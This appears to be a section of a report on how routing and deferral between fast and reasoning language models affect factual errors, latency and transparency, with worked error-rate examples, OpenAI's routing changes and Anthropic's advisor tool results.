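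The same design could measure how routing affects factual errors. One group of users would get only the fast model, and a second would use the router. A third would get reasoning-model answers as often as the second, but for randomly chosen questions. The factual-error rates OpenAI published for GPT-5 come from offline tests of single models, and Anthropic's advisor results come from benchmarks. Neither shows how many false answers users received before and after a system began passing questions to another model.

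Usage figures do not show how much routing reduces errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* states that the lowest reasoning settings account for the vast majority of usage, so the default model's error rate matters most to users. But even an exact deferral rate would not be enough to determine the effect of routing, which also depends on which conversations are deferred. If a router sent a random tenth of conversations to the reasoning model, the GPT-5 figures imply that the share of responses with a major error would fall from 11.6% to 10.9%. If it sent only those whose responses the reasoning model would correct, the share could fall as low as 1.6%. Cost savings do not measure the reduction in errors either, since they depend on how many questions stay with the cheap model, not on whether its answers are true.

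A new model can also reduce errors without any routing. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports an internal test on financial, medical and legal prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna, the new model for free users, gave about 62% fewer responses with at least one factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer. For every 100 erroneous responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, Luna would give about 38 and Sol about 32, so sending every question from Luna to Sol would remove only about a sixth of Luna's erroneous responses, much less than replacing GPT-5.5 Instant did.

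### Rules that go out of date

The benefit of a deferral rule depends on how often each model is wrong, so updating either model can stop the rule from reducing errors. Suppose a first model's low-confidence answers are wrong 40% of the time, and the target model is wrong on 15% of the same questions. Deferring 100 of these questions removes 25 false answers. If an update lowers the first model's error rate at the same confidence scores to 10%, the same threshold adds 5 false answers per 100 deferrals and makes users wait longer.

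OpenAI changed one of its own routing rules for a similar reason within two months of launching GPT-5. In September 2025, it began testing a system that moved sensitive and emotional conversations to a reasoning model or a specially designed version of GPT-5. Safety policy prompted these switches, rather than doubt about facts. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that each switch applied to a single message. On 3 October, OpenAI updated the fast model and said it now handled signs of acute distress as well as the reasoning model did. The update removed the reason for the handover, so ChatGPT began sending these conversations to the fast model instead.

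OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports separate tests of the 15 August and 3 October versions, including on SimpleQA. A developer who treats "GPT-5" as one fixed model could miss a change that affects the deferral threshold. OpenAI also replaced the default fast model for paying users six times between August 2025 and October 2026, about every ten weeks. Each replacement would require a new set of calibration questions.

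Target models also change. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings and, by mistake, at the Extended setting, which it restored on 4 February. Until then, users who chose Extended for difficult questions got less thinking than before.

Anthropic's tests show that a rule that helps one executor model may not help another. Developers can add a reminder to consult the advisor if the executor hasn't done so by its second turn. The reminder raised the share of tasks that Haiku 4.5 completed by about 7 percentage points, made no measurable difference to Sonnet, and slightly lowered Opus's results. On tasks where the executor would normally first ask for advice at the seventh turn or later, an early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the advisor had too little information.

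### Visibility and delay

Users who don't know which model answered cannot adjust their trust in the answer, and their complaints are hard to trace to a particular model. In September 2025, Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but the model could change between messages, so a user would have had to ask repeatedly. Some fallback models, such as GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, do not appear in the model selection menu.

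Developers have more information but can also lack important details. Anthropic's usage records list each call to the advisor and the model that handled it. When the advisor is the newest Opus model, however, the developer receives the advice encrypted and can't read it to find out whether a false claim began with the advisor or the executor. If the advisor is overloaded, the executor receives an error and continues without advice. An application that ignores these errors could lose its protection during busy periods while appearing to work normally.

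Deferral also makes some users wait much longer than average. If the first model takes 2 seconds, the target takes 30, and the system defers 10% of questions, the average wait is 5 seconds, but a deferred question takes 32. With the advisor tool, the executor's output stops while the advisor works, and the advice arrives all at once.

Providers have a commercial reason to keep waits short. OpenAI said it reduced thinking time in January 2026 because users preferred faster responses, a preference that can conflict with accuracy. GPT-6, released in ChatGPT in October 2026, can start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and add findings later. This shortens the wait for the first words, but someone who stops reading early could miss a correction.
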